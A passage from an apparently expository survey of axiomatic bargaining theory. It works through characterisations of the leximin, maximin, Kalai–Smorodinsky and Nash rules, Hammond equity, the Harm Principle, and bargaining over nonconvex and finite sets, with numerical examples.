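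For two people, the axioms with this restriction characterise leximin. Let (t, t) be the egalitarian point of a set S, and choose s slightly below t and a between s and t. The kite with corners (0, 0), (a, 0), (s, s) and (0, a) lies inside S. It is symmetric, so F picks (s, s) from it. This agreement is unforced because every boundary point near (s, s) is also Pareto optimal, so both people must get at least s in S. Since s can be as close to t as we like, both get at least t. If (t, t) is Pareto optimal in S, F must pick it. Otherwise (t, t) lies on a horizontal or vertical stretch of the boundary, and by Pareto optimality F picks the end where one person gets more than t. Both outcomes are leximin.

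Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, characterises leximin by Pareto efficiency, symmetry, individual monotonicity and independence of individually irrational points, again for any number of people. The last axiom makes the outcome depend only on the part of the feasible set that leaves nobody below the disagreement point, which seems a mild requirement because somebody would reject any other outcome. Chen applies individual monotonicity to the whole feasible set, which makes that axiom much stronger.

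To see why, take the set with corners (0, 0), (9, 0), (4.5, 4.5) and (0, 6) and let it grow into the running example with corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lowers person 2's payoff from 3.6 to 3.43. Ordinary individual monotonicity permits this because person 1's ideal payoff has risen from 9 to 12. Now extend both sets below person 2's disagreement point by continuing their last edges in straight lines until person 1's payoff is 18. The smaller set then ends at (18, −9) and the larger one at (18, −4). Person 1 can get at most 18 in either set, so the larger one gives person 1 no new payoffs, and person 2 must not lose. The added points cannot affect the outcome, so person 2 must not lose in the original sets either.

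Individual monotonicity has become close to strong monotonicity. Imai's version avoids this by excluding outcomes that give anyone more than their ideal payoff, which is why the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies it.

The same device protects both people when the kite in the earlier proof grows into S, so for two people the proof carries over to Chen's axioms. The device fails for the rectangle because the rectangle's top edge is flat. However much person 1 gives up, a convex extension cannot raise person 2 above 1 without changing the part of the set where both people get at least 0. Person 1 therefore has no protection when the rectangle grows, and leximin can move from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5).

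Chang and Hwang's (1999) *A characterization of the leximin solution of the bargaining problem* characterises the rule by Pareto optimality, a comprehensive hull axiom and duplicated individual monotonicity. The comprehensive hull of a set adds every point that people could reach by discarding utility. The theorem assumes neither symmetry nor anonymity, so duplicated individual monotonicity must also exclude rules that favour particular people, such as the serial dictatorial rule, which is Pareto optimal and is not affected by adding inferior points.

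Another theorem in Thomson and Lensberg's 1989 book shows that, in the previous section's setting with an infinite pool of people, leximin of raw gains is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, individual monotonicity and consistency.

| Theorem | Gains compared | What replaces strong monotonicity | Other axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai | fractions of ideal gains | individual monotonicity, ignoring payoffs above the ideal; contraction independence with a fixed ideal point | Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance |
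| Chun and Peters | raw | monotonicity from unforced agreements only | Pareto optimality, anonymity |
| Chang and Hwang | raw | duplicated individual monotonicity | Pareto optimality, comprehensive hull axiom |
| Chen | raw | individual monotonicity over the whole feasible set | Pareto efficiency, symmetry, independence of individually irrational points |
| Thomson and Lensberg | raw | individual monotonicity and consistency | Pareto optimality, anonymity |

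Other characterisations of leximin of raw gains do not start from growing sets. *Lexicographic egalitarian solution and uncertainty in the disagreement point* (Chun 1989) starts from uncertainty about the fallback. *Characterization of the lexicographic egalitarian solution in the two-person bargaining problem* (Mori 2017) uses an axiom requiring that applying the same increasing function to both people's utilities transforms the outcome by that function and changes nothing else. The axiom suits leximin because such a function never changes who is worse off.

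### What dropping efficiency allows

Driesen drops Pareto optimality from Thomson and Lensberg's theorem. He reads bargaining rules as descriptions of real negotiations, which often end inefficiently because of delay or because people do not know each other's utilities. The rules that satisfy the remaining axioms, anonymity, individual monotonicity and consistency, are exactly the truncated leximin rules. Each of these fixes a cap α and gives every person the smaller of α and their leximin payoff. In the opening example, a cap of 2 gives (2, 2, 1). An infinite cap gives leximin, and a cap of zero leaves everyone at the disagreement point.

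The proof starts with problems that involve only one person. Let f(x) be what the rule gives someone who could have up to x. Individual monotonicity implies that f never decreases, and the other axioms imply that it has no jumps. The remaining task is to show that f(x) is the smaller of α and x.

Suppose instead that a person alone always takes half of what is available, so that f(x) = x/2. By consistency, each person in a pair must then get half of the most they could have, given the other's payoff. In the set with corners (0, 0), (2.25, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2), the only outcome with this property is (1, 1). If the corner (2, 1) moves out to (2.25, 1), the only such outcome is (1.125, 0.95). Neither person's highest possible payoff has changed, so individual monotonicity requires that neither lose, but person 2 loses 0.05. Driesen constructs a pair of sets like this wherever f is increasing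 but gives a person less than is available.

The cap is also the same for groups of every size, because all but one person can leave any group, and consistency requires the remaining person's payoff to stay the same. Under the truncated egalitarian rules, by contrast, the cap may fall as the group grows.

Truncated rules still favour the worse off. At a truncated outcome, no feasible change narrows the gap between two people by raising the lower payoff and reducing the higher one while everyone else's payoff stays the same. But once everyone has reached the cap, doubling the feasible set leaves all payoffs unchanged.

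As with the truncated egalitarian rules, homogeneity and strong individual rationality together exclude every finite cap. This leaves only leximin, so the theorem does not need an efficiency axiom. Driesen questions whether homogeneity describes behaviour accurately, since people may bargain differently when more is at stake. He points out that a weaker condition would be enough: enlarging or shrinking the whole problem always changes the outcome.

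The only rule that satisfies full scale invariance, anonymity, individual monotonicity and consistency is the one that always selects the disagreement point. Imai's rule satisfies the first three, so it is not consistent.

### Unequal weights

Anonymity is hard to defend if a rule is meant to describe people who differ in skill, effort or commitment. Driesen's 2012 paper therefore gives each person a positive weight and raises the fractions of their ideal gains in proportion to these weights, freezing them as before. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the opening example leads to (4, 2, 1). Persons 1 and 2 are blocked at two thirds and one third of their ideal payoffs, and person 3 then rises to 1.

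Only these rules satisfy Pareto optimality, scale invariance, Imai's individual monotonicity, strict gains for everyone and a stronger form of restricted contraction independence. The stronger form applies when a subgroup's options shrink so that all its members' ideal payoffs fall by the same factor. If the old outcome is still feasible and everyone outside the subgroup gets the same as before, the outcome must not change.

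Requiring this of the whole group is enough for two people but not for three, as an example from the paper shows. Persons 1 and 2 divide 4 units, and person 3 can have up to 1. A rule first raises all three to (1, 1, 1) and then serves person 1 before person 2, which gives (3, 1, 1). Now suppose persons 1 and 2 can each have at most 3.6. The rule raises people in proportion to their ideal payoffs, so its first stop moves to (0.9, 0.9, 1) and its final outcome to (3.1, 0.9, 1), even though (3, 1, 1) is still available. The weaker axiom allows this change because person 3's ideal payoff has not fallen with the others'. The stronger axiom rules it out because it also applies to persons 1 and 2 by themselves.

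*Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) gives another characterisation of the weighted rules, based on renegotiation. Driesen assumes that a person's ideal payoff, the highest they could get, affects how much they can demand. If some people leave with their shares and this lowers the ideal payoffs of two others by different proportions, what one of them could get by renegotiating is a poor guide to what was fair before. Conditional consistency therefore requires an agreement to survive renegotiation between two people only if their ideal payoffs have changed in the same proportion. Together with several standard axioms, but without anonymity, this condition singles out the weighted rules.

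The condition is a reasonable response to the failure in the arrival example, where person 2 reopened the Kalai–Smorodinsky division because person 3 had left. But it helps only someone who already thinks ideal payoffs should matter. An arbitrator who compares raw gains has no reason to limit consistency this way, and leximin of raw gains satisfies consistency without the limit.

### Discontinuity

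Leximin's efficiency makes it discontinuous. Suppose person 1 can get at most 2 and the top edge of the feasible set runs from (0, 1 + e) to (2, 1 − e). For every small e above zero, the edge slopes downwards through (1, 1), so (1, 1) is Pareto optimal and leximin picks it. At e = 0 the edge is flat and leximin picks (2, 1), so person 1's payoff jumps from 1 to 2.

With e = 0.01, person 1 could have 2 instead of 1 if person 2 gave up a hundredth of a unit, but leximin does not allow it. At e = 0, person 2 gives up nothing, and leximin gives person 1 the whole extra unit. An arbitrator who estimates utilities with some error may be unable to tell these cases apart. The egalitarian rule picks (1, 1) in both and wastes the extra unit at e = 0. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule changes only slightly, from about (1.96, 0.99) at e = 0.01 to (2, 1) at e = 0.

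Any Pareto optimal rule that divides gains equally wherever equal gains are efficient has this jump, however it breaks ties, because (2, 1) is the only Pareto optimal point at e = 0.

Imai's rule is continuous for two people, for whom it coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but not for three. Suppose nobody can get more than 1, and x₁ + x₂ + e·x₃ can be at most 1 + e/2. For every small e above zero, the outcome is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), because person 3 can gain only if person 1 or person 2 loses. At e = 0, person 3 can gain without lowering the others' payoffs, so the outcome is (1/2, 1/2, 1).

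## Which principles for ranking utility vectors give maximin or leximin?

Leximin can compare any two utility vectors, feasible or not, so we can characterise it without mentioning feasible sets. Social choice theorists usually rank all utility vectors first and then choose the best feasible one. To apply this method to bargaining, we put the disagreement point at the origin, so that (10, 1) means a gain of 10 for person 1 and 1 for person 2.

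A ranking is a transitive relation "at least as good as" between vectors, which means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The vector x is better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. The leximin ranking puts (3, 2) above (10, 1), and (10, 1) above (1, 1). The maximin ranking compares only the smallest utilities, so it also puts (3, 2) first but treats (10, 1) and (1, 1) as equally good.

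The main theorems use four principles.

- Anonymity: rearranging the utilities among the people gives an equally good vector, so (10, 1) and (1, 10) are equally good.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone has more in x than in y, x is better.
- Strong Pareto: if somebody has more in x than in y and nobody has less, x is better.
- Hammond equity: if yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ for two people i and j, and everyone else has the same utility in x and y, then x is at least as good as y.

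Under Hammond equity, a change is acceptable if it narrows the gap between a better-off and a worse-off person, keeps their order and affects nobody else. For example, in the move from (10, 1) to (3, 2), person 2 gains 1, and person 1 loses 7 but stays ahead.

### The leximin theorem

Leximin is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity, a result Peter Hammond published in 1976. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), d'Aspremont and Gevers used his argument for a version in which the vector with the smaller utility gap must be strictly better. Sen gave a closely related derivation in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*.

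The proof for two people compares two utility vectors, u and v. Anonymity lets us list the smaller utility first in each. If the smaller utilities are equal, strong Pareto ranks the vector with the larger second utility higher, as leximin does. Otherwise, let u be the vector with the larger minimum, so u₁ > v₁. If u₂ is at least v₂, strong Pareto ranks u above v.

This leaves the case in which v₂ > u₂. Let w₁ < w₂ be two numbers strictly between v₁ and u₁. The vector (w₁, w₂) narrows the gap in v, so by Hammond equity it is at least as good as v. But u gives both people more than (w₁, w₂), so u is better than v. For v = (1, 10) and u = (2, 3), (w₁, w₂) could be (1.2, 1.5).

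With more people, we can apply the same step to one pair at a time. Compare (1, 10, 10, 10) with (2, 2, 2, 2). We pair person 1 with each of the others in turn, moving from (1, 10, 10, 10) to (1.1, 1.9, 10, 10), then to (1.2, 1.9, 1.8, 10), and then to (1.3, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7). By Hammond equity, none of these moves makes the vector worse. Everyone has more in (2, 2, 2, 2) than in the last vector, so (2, 2, 2, 2) is better than (1, 10, 10, 10). If two vectors have the same lowest utilities, we keep those utilities fixed and start the chain at the first rank where the vectors differ. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond 1979) showed more generally that a principle of equity for conflicts between two people extends to all social choices, assuming that any combination of welfare levels can arise and that the choice between two options does not depend on other options.

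The leximin ranking has only one best point on a convex feasible set, because the midpoint between two different, equally good vectors would be better than both. Choosing this point gives the leximin rule of the previous section.

Equality comes from Hammond equity here, whereas in Kalai's theorem it came entirely from symmetry. Even without anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity imply that the vector with the larger minimum ranks higher. This is because we can choose the intermediate vectors in the proof so that the worst-off person in v, the vector with the smaller minimum, stays worst off. Anonymity matters only when the minimums are equal.

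### The maximin ranking

The maximin ranking violates strong Pareto, since it treats (10, 1) and (1, 1) as equally good. It satisfies continuity, which leximin violates. Continuity requires that if every vector in a convergent sequence is at least as good as u, so is the limit, and that if u is at least as good as every vector in the sequence, it is at least as good as the limit. Leximin ranks (1 + ε, 2) above (1, 10) for every positive ε, but ranks the limit (1, 2) below (1, 10).

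*A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) replaces strong Pareto with weak Pareto and adds continuity, which leaves maximin as the only ranking that satisfies the axioms. For example, the axioms imply that u = (2, 2, 3) is better than v = (1, 10, 20). By weak Pareto, (1.2, 21, 21) is better than v. By Hammond equity, (1.5, 1.8, 1.8) is at least as good as (1.2, 21, 21). By weak Pareto again, u is better than (1.5, 1.8, 1.8), and therefore better than v. If two vectors u and v instead have the same minimum, adding any small amount to everyone's utility in u makes it better than v, and subtracting one makes it worse. By continuity, u and v are then equally good.

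The proof needs Hammond equity only when there is one worst-off person and all the others are equally well off. Bosmans and Ooghe call this restricted version weak Hammond equity and prefer it on egalitarian grounds. Full Hammond equity approves the move from (10, 100, 1000, 1000) to (11, 11, 1000, 1000), although it raises the Gini coefficient and several other common measures of inequality. The second person moves closer to the first but much further from the two at the top. Changes that weak Hammond equity approves always reduce inequality. However, an objection to the size of the losses applies to the weak axiom too, since it still approves a move from (1, 21, 21) to (1.1, 1.2, 1.2).

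Bosmans and Ooghe also assume anonymity, but the proof does not need it, because the same person can be worst off in v and in both intermediate vectors. Their example of a ranking that violates only anonymity is not transitive. In it, u is at least as good as v only if some person is worst off in both. It ranks (1, 2) at least as good as (1, 1), and (1, 1) at least as good as (2, 1), but it does not rank (1, 2) against (2, 1). So Miyagishima (2010), in *A characterization of the maximin social ordering*, was right to use only Hammond equity, continuity and weak Pareto.

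### How much Hammond equity demands

Hammond equity sets no limit on how much the better-off person may lose and no minimum on how much the worse-off person must gain. Under the axiom, (1.02, 1.01) is at least as good as (1,000,000, 1). The chain in the leximin proof also shows that the number of losers does not matter, since with a million well-off people instead of three it would have a million steps. d'Aspremont and Gevers call their version of the axiom "extreme equity" and think its extremism is clearest when the worst-off person is in conflict with everyone else and still wins.

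In bargaining, the worse-off person is the one who has gained less from the agreement. A millionaire who gains 1 therefore has priority over a poor partner who gains 10. This may suit an arbitrator dividing the benefits of one deal, but it removes the priority for badly-off people that makes Hammond equity attractive in discussions of social justice.

As Bosmans and Ooghe report, Hammond replied that the axiom is demanding only if we can compare differences in utility between people. Otherwise, it is meaningless to say that one person lost more than another gained. This reply is harder to use in bargaining, because the numbers in the ranked vectors are gains over disagreement, and the egalitarian rule treats a unit of gain to one person as equal to a unit of gain to another.

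Others have looked for weaker assumptions. Tungodden's *Hammond Equity* shows that a very weak equity condition for two people still leads to leximin. d'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They allow comparisons of utility levels but not of utility gains, and their other axioms then leave only leximin and leximax, which gives priority to the best off. They exclude leximax with a separate axiom.

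### Equality from non-interference?

*'Non-interference' implies equality* (Mariotti and Veneziani 2009) derives leximin from a Harm Principle that has its roots in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and does not mention equality. Suppose that u is better than v, and that person i then suffers a loss in both vectors while everyone else's utility stays the same. If i still has more in the reduced u than in the reduced v, the reduced u must still be better, so society may not turn against i because of a misfortune that affected nobody else. Leximin is the only complete ranking (one that compares every pair of vectors) that satisfies this principle, anonymity and strong Pareto.

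Suppose, for example, that a ranking puts (10, 1) above (3, 2), as a utilitarian would. By anonymity, it also puts (10, 1) above (2, 3). Let person 1's utility fall from 10 to 2.5 in the first vector and from 2 to 1.5 in the second. Person 1 still has more in the first, so the Harm Principle requires the ranking to put (2.5, 1) above (1.5, 3). But (1.5, 3) is as good as (3, 1.5), which gives both people more than (2.5, 1). This is a contradiction. If (10, 1) and (3, 2) were equally good, replacing (3, 2) with a slightly lower vector would lead to the same contradiction.

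One objection is that the result is less surprising than it looks, because anonymity and the Harm Principle already imply Hammond equity for complete rankings. Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2014), in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, respond with a weaker principle that allows society to become indifferent after the loss but not to reverse its preference. This principle and anonymity do not imply Hammond equity, since a ranking that counts how many people reach a decent standard of living satisfies both but violates Hammond equity. The weaker principle still leads to leximin when combined with strong Pareto, anonymity and completeness, and to maximin when weak Pareto and continuity replace strong Pareto.

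The equality comes from anonymity. Lombardi and colleagues point out that lexicographic dictatorships, which always put one named person first, satisfy all the axioms for leximin except anonymity. In the example, anonymity let us replace (3, 2) with (2, 3), which turned a conflict between two people into a change in one person's stake.

The mirror image of the Harm Principle protects people whose utility rises in both vectors. Suppose that a ranking puts (3, 2) above (10, 1), as leximin does, and that person 2's utility then rises from 2 to 9 in the first vector and from 1 to 8 in the second. The mirror principle requires (3, 9) to be better than (10, 8). But (10, 8) is as good as (8, 10), which gives both people more than (3, 9). The mirror principle therefore excludes leximin, and Lombardi and Veneziani use it to characterise leximax in societies with infinitely many people.

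An anonymous, strongly Paretian and complete ranking therefore cannot protect people after both losses and gains. Mariotti and Veneziani (2013) proved in *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* that, without anonymity, the only rankings that protect people in both cases and satisfy weak Pareto are dictatorial. Mariotti and Veneziani (2017) present this as a problem for liberal political philosophy, since some people's appeals to be left alone must fail. It is also a problem for the argument for leximin, because equality follows only if we protect people after losses but not after gains. Lombardi and colleagues defend this choice by saying that someone who has just suffered a loss would experience a reversal as an unjustified punishment.

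But a ranking can change for reasons other than punishment. Before the loss, person 1 had 8 units at stake in the choice between (10, 1) and (2, 3), and person 2 had 2. Afterwards, person 1 has 1 and person 2 still has 2, so a utilitarian now favours person 2. Lombardi and colleagues accept that their principle ignores the size of such changes, but reply that it expresses a liberal view on which those sizes do not matter. Someone who rejects Hammond equity because it ignores how much people lose can reject the Harm Principle for the same reason.

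### The Suppes–Sen principle and the Nash rule

Together, anonymity and the Pareto principle can settle some comparisons without any equity axiom. For example, (10, 3) is better than (2, 9), because the rearrangement (3, 10) gives both people more. The Suppes–Sen principle says that x is better than y whenever some rearrangement of x gives everyone more than y. It does not rank (10, 1) against (3, 2).

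Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* applies this principle to bargaining by requiring that a rule never pick an outcome if a better one in this sense is feasible. The egalitarian, utilitarian and Nash rules all satisfy this requirement, but the Nash rule is the only scale-invariant rule that does.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, for instance, picks (6.86, 3.43) in the running example. Multiplying person 1's utilities by 0.58 changes this outcome to (3.98, 3.43) and the Nash outcome from (6, 4) to (3.48, 4). Swapping the two utilities in the new Nash outcome gives (4, 3.48), which is more for both people than (3.98, 3.43).

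The same method excludes every other outcome. Let n be the Nash outcome and suppose that a scale-invariant rule picks a different point s, with both coordinates positive. If we multiply person 1's utilities by λ, the rearranged Nash outcome is (n₂, λn₁) and the rule picks (λs₁, s₂). The rearranged Nash outcome gives both people more if λ lies between s₂/n₁ and n₂/s₁. Such a λ exists exactly when s₁s₂ < n₁n₂, which always holds because n has the largest product of gains. If s gives somebody zero or less, a suitable λ is even easier to find. The Nash rule itself never violates the principle, since a better outcome would have a larger product. The proof uses neither contraction independence nor symmetry.

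Mariotti imagines an arbitrator who believes that utilities are comparable but cannot find out how. To be sure of satisfying the Suppes–Sen principle whatever the true scales are, the arbitrator has to use the Nash rule. This is a good argument for caution when the scales are unknown, but it does not count against the egalitarian rule when they are known, because the arbitrator then only has to satisfy the principle on one pair of scales, and the egalitarian rule does.

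For convex, comprehensive sets, Mariotti shows that the choice axioms of weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and contraction independence together imply the Suppes–Sen requirement. Suppose that a rule that satisfies these axioms picks s, although some feasible t gives both people more than the rearrangement (s₂, s₁). Then (s₂, s₁) is feasible too. By contraction independence, the rule also picks s from the triangle with corners (0, 0), s and (s₂, s₁). This triangle is symmetric, so the symmetry axiom gives s₁ = s₂. Then t gives both people more than s, which contradicts weak Pareto optimality.

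### What a ranking adds, and what it assumes

A rule selects an outcome from each set but does not show how two rejected outcomes compare. If a rule instead chooses the best point in every set according to a single ranking of outcomes, it satisfies contraction independence whenever the best point is unique. Conversely, Mariotti notes that for finite sets, a rule that satisfies contraction independence always maximises some relation between outcomes. The connection is more complicated for infinite sets.

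The egalitarian rule chooses (1, 1) from the rectangle with sides 2 and 1. Any ranking that leads to this choice must put (1, 1) above (2, 1), even though person 1 gets less and person 2 gets no more. A defender of the egalitarian rule therefore has to justify it by something other than a ranking of outcomes, such as the principle that nobody should lose when new options become available.

A ranking assumes that the comparison between two outcomes never depends on what else is feasible. This excludes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because its choice between two feasible agreements can change when we remove others, as it did in the running example. Someone who thinks that a person's best possible payoff affects what they can fairly claim will reject this assumption before considering Hammond equity.

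A ranking of utility vectors also assumes that nothing except utility matters. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that this follows from strong Pareto and the requirement that the comparison of two states depend only on people's utilities in those states. Amartya Sen illustrates how much the assumption excludes with two cases. In the first, a tax lowers a rich person's utility from 10 to 8 and raises a poor person's from 4 to 7. In the second, a cheerful motorcyclist falls into a ditch and a miserable pedestrian enjoys the sight, and their utilities change by the same amounts. Under Hammond equity, (8, 7) is at least as good as (10, 4), so both the tax and the accident are acceptable.

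## What remains when the feasible set is not convex?

Suppose two people must choose one of three projects, which would give them gains of (10, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 7). If they cannot agree, neither gains anything. If they can draw lots, they can pick (2, 7) with probability 9/14 and (10, 1) otherwise, so each expects to gain about 4.86. This is the egalitarian outcome of the convex set that lotteries create. Without lotteries, only the three projects and disagreement remain, and no project gives equal gains.

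Most of the theorems so far assume convex sets because people can agree to a lottery over outcomes. This reason fails if the law or the parties rule out lotteries over indivisible goods. It also fails if people do not maximise expected utility, since a coin toss between two agreements may then be worth less to them than the average of the two agreements' utilities. Hougaard and Tvede, in *n-Person Nonconvex Bargaining*, also mention contracts, such as those in employment, that must preserve someone's incentives and may not allow random terms. Robert Bishop showed in 1960 that even two firms facing ordinary demand can have a nonconvex feasible set if their marginal costs differ and they cannot make side payments.

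Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, object to lotteries even where people could use them, because people end up with the lottery's result, which may be very unequal. In their example, two free people toss a coin to decide who becomes the other's slave. Both may prefer this gamble to staying free, and their expected gains are equal, but hardly anyone would call the resulting society egalitarian. The loser will also break the agreement unless a binding contract prevents it. In the project example, the lottery leaves one person with only 1 with probability 5/14, whereas (3, 2) guarantees both at least 2. An arbitrator who cares about equal chances can accept the lottery, but one who cares about equal results needs a theory for nonconvex sets.

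### Several best points and two kinds of symmetry

Let L be the set of all points that lie below (12, 4.5) or below (4.5, 12). It is comprehensive and symmetric, but it has a notch at (4.5, 4.5). The two outer corners have the same Nash product (54) and the same sum of gains (16.5), and they also tie under leximin. A convex set containing both corners would also contain their midpoint, (8.25, 8.25). The midpoint has the same sum of gains, but its product and smallest gain are both larger, so the Nash rule and leximin would rank it above either corner. In L, a rule has to return both corners or break the tie in some other way.

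If a rule returns a set of outcomes, contraction independence needs a new form. The usual one requires that if B lies inside A and contains at least one outcome chosen from A, then the outcomes chosen from B are exactly those chosen from A that B still contains. This suits an arbitrator who is indifferent between the chosen outcomes, but *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* points out that it suits an undecided arbitrator less well. An arbitrator who cannot rank an equal outcome against an unequal one with a higher total may accept both. If a new outcome then gives everyone more than the equal one but has a lower total than the unequal one, the arbitrator could sensibly replace the equal outcome with the new one and keep the unequal one. The axiom forbids this because it does not allow the arbitrator to keep only one of the two original outcomes.

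Symmetry splits into two conditions. Anonymity requires that if a rule chooses (12, 4.5) from L, it must also choose (4.5, 12). The stronger condition, which Xu and Yoshihara call strong symmetry in their 2020 survey, requires every outcome chosen from a symmetric set to give everyone the same utility. The two conditions are equivalent for a rule that picks a single outcome, because only a point with equal coordinates stays the same when people trade places. The Nash rule that returns every point maximising the Nash product satisfies anonymity but not strong symmetry.

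### The egalitarian rule on comprehensive sets

The egalitarian rule does not have this difficulty. In any closed, bounded and comprehensive set, the line of equal gains from the disagreement point has a last feasible point, which the rule selects. If another outcome gave everyone more, the group could discard utility until the gains were equal and reach a higher point on the line. The egalitarian point is therefore weakly Pareto optimal, whether or not the set is convex. On strictly comprehensive sets, it is still the only point in the maximin set, because the earlier argument did not use convexity.

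Conley and Wilkie proved that Kalai's theorem holds without convexity: on closed, bounded, comprehensive sets in which everyone can gain, the egalitarian rule is the only single-valued rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, translation invariance and strong monotonicity. The proof is shorter than the convex one. In the rectangle with sides 2 and 1, each person gets at least 1 because the rectangle contains the unit square, as before. The rectangle also lies inside the symmetric set of points in the square with side 2 that give at least one person no more than 1. A symmetric and weakly Pareto optimal rule must pick (1, 1) from that set, so by strong monotonicity nobody gets more than 1 in the rectangle.

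This step requires the rule to pick (1, 1) from a set that also contains (2, 1), which is better for one person and no worse for the other. We can avoid the step by using the device from the convex proof, here adding a square of side 1 + δ to the rectangle, for some small positive δ. The rule must pick the corner (1 + δ, 1 + δ) from the combined set, so neither person gets more than 1 + δ in the rectangle. The theorem therefore needs symmetry only for squares (or cubes, for larger groups), where equal division gives everyone their best possible payoff.

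Xu and Yoshihara drop monotonicity. With the disagreement point fixed at the origin, the egalitarian rule is the only rule on comprehensive sets that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, strong symmetry and contraction independence, even among rules that may return several outcomes. In the running example, S has corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6). Every point of S gives somebody at most 4.5, so S lies inside L. Strong symmetry and weak Pareto optimality make (4.5, 4.5) the outcome in L, and contraction independence makes it the outcome in S too.

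On convex sets, these three axioms also allowed the Nash rule, and Xu and Yoshihara needed expansion independence to exclude it. Once non-convex sets are allowed, strong symmetry excludes it. For example, a rule that maximises the product of two people's gains and breaks ties in favour of person 1 satisfies weak Pareto optimality, contraction independence and symmetry on all convex sets. It violates symmetry only on non-convex sets such as L, where it picks (12, 4.5).

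This makes the shorter list less persuasive than it looks. In L, strong symmetry and weak Pareto optimality together require the group to refuse 7.5 extra units for one person, even though the other would lose nothing. Someone who cares only about the worst off has no reason to refuse them, since the smallest gain is 4.5 either way. Kalai's list is easier to defend on nonconvex sets because it relies so little on its symmetry axiom. Xu and Yoshihara present their theorem as a strengthening of Conley and Wilkie's, arguing that strong monotonicity and weak Pareto optimality imply contraction independence. As on convex sets, this implication can fail where the boundary is flat.

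The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also carries over to non-convex sets, where it keeps weak Pareto optimality and monotonicity for sets with the same ideal point. But it loses an advantage over the egalitarian rule, because its outcome for two people is always Pareto optimal only on convex sets. In L it picks (4.5, 4.5), which is only weakly Pareto optimal.

### Repairing Nash's theorem

Xu and Yoshihara extend the Nash rule to non-convex sets by keeping every point with the largest product of utilities. Their axioms are Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance and contraction independence. In the set of points below (3, 12), (6, 6) or (9, 4), all three corners have a product of 36. Multiplying person 1's utilities by 4 and person 2's by 3 turns (3, 12) into (12, 36) and (9, 4) into (36, 12). These two points are mirror images, so if they are the only corners, anonymity puts both in the solution.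 Any two points with equal products can be rescaled into mirror images in this way.

Others require a single outcome. Some rules that select one of the product-maximising points satisfy contraction independence, although Conley and Wilkie state that none do. One example is the rule that always selects the product-maximising point person 1 prefers, because removing other points does not change which one that is. According to Xu and Yoshihara's survey, Qin, Tan and Wong proved in 2017 that for two people exactly two single-valued rules satisfy strict individual rationality, scale invariance, contraction independence and equal division of a fixed total. One favours person 1 in every tie, and the other favours person 2.

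Conley and Wilkie themselves propose the Nash extension. It first finds the Nash outcome that lotteries would allow, then moves from the disagreement point towards it and stops at the last feasible point. This rule is single-valued, symmetric and continuous. Instead of contraction independence, it satisfies ethical monotonicity, which requires that nobody lose when the set grows, provided that the rule's choice from the larger set with lotteries was already available in the smaller set with lotteries. But its choices can be wasteful. In the set of points at or below (1, 36), (2, 18) or (36, 1), lotteries would lead to (18.5, 18.5), so the Nash extension picks (2, 2), although person 2 could have 18 without person 1 losing anything.

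### Finite sets

On a finite set, the egalitarian rule can fail to select any agreement. In the project example, disagreement is the only one of the four outcomes that gives equal gains. If we add every point below the three projects, the set becomes comprehensive and the egalitarian outcome is (2, 2). But the two people can reach (2, 2) only by choosing (3, 2) and destroying one unit of person 1's gain, or by choosing (2, 7) and destroying five units of person 2's. Maximin works without the added points. The smallest gain is 2 at both (3, 2) and (2, 7), so maximin ranks them equally, and leximin picks (2, 7).

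The Pareto axioms, anonymity, translation invariance and contraction independence still make sense, but strong symmetry does not. *Rational Bargaining* points out that it would force the group to choose (0, 0) from a set that contains only (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1).

Strong monotonicity also fails. If (3, 2) is the only project, even weak Pareto optimality requires the group to choose it, and the same holds for (2, 7). When both are available, strong monotonicity would require at least (3, 7), which is not feasible. On comprehensive sets, the egalitarian rule avoids this conflict by picking (2, 2) from the box below each point, but here (2, 2) is not available. So Kalai's theorem has no counterpart for finite sets. Expansion independence fails on the same two projects.

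The theorems about rankings still hold, because they concern utility vectors and do not depend on the feasible set. Any finite set has at least one best vector, so someone who accepts Hammond equity, anonymity and strong Pareto can apply leximin directly to the three projects.

Hougaard and Tvede (2003), in *Nonconvex n-person bargaining*, instead use the bargaining axioms of Pareto optimality, restricted forms of symmetry and scale invariance, and comprehensive monotonicity to characterise a family of efficient maxmin rules. These rules generalise the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to nonconvex sets. Since the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule compares fractions of ideal gains, its maximin version can disagree with maximin of raw gains. In the project example the ideal point is (10, 7). The smallest fractions are 1/7 for (10, 1), 2/7 for (3, 2) and 1/5 for (2, 7), so this version selects (3, 2).

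Hougaard and Tvede also prove that problems whose feasible sets consist of smooth pieces typically have only one efficient maxmin outcome, so ties are rare. A small change can also break a tie between raw gains. If the second project gave (3, 2.1) instead of (3, 2), maximin and leximin would both choose it. Person 2 would then get 2.1 instead of the 7 that leximin gave before, because one of person 2's options had improved.

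Their later paper treats raw gains and proportional rules. They find it hard to justify rules that are not Pareto optimal, so under their rules the group moves from the disagreement point in a fixed direction as far as the comprehensive version of the set allows, then jumps to a Pareto optimal outcome that gives nobody less. With equal weights, the group goes to (2, 2), then jumps to (3, 2) or (2, 7). The equal-weight rules are exactly those that always select a Pareto optimal member of the maximin set.

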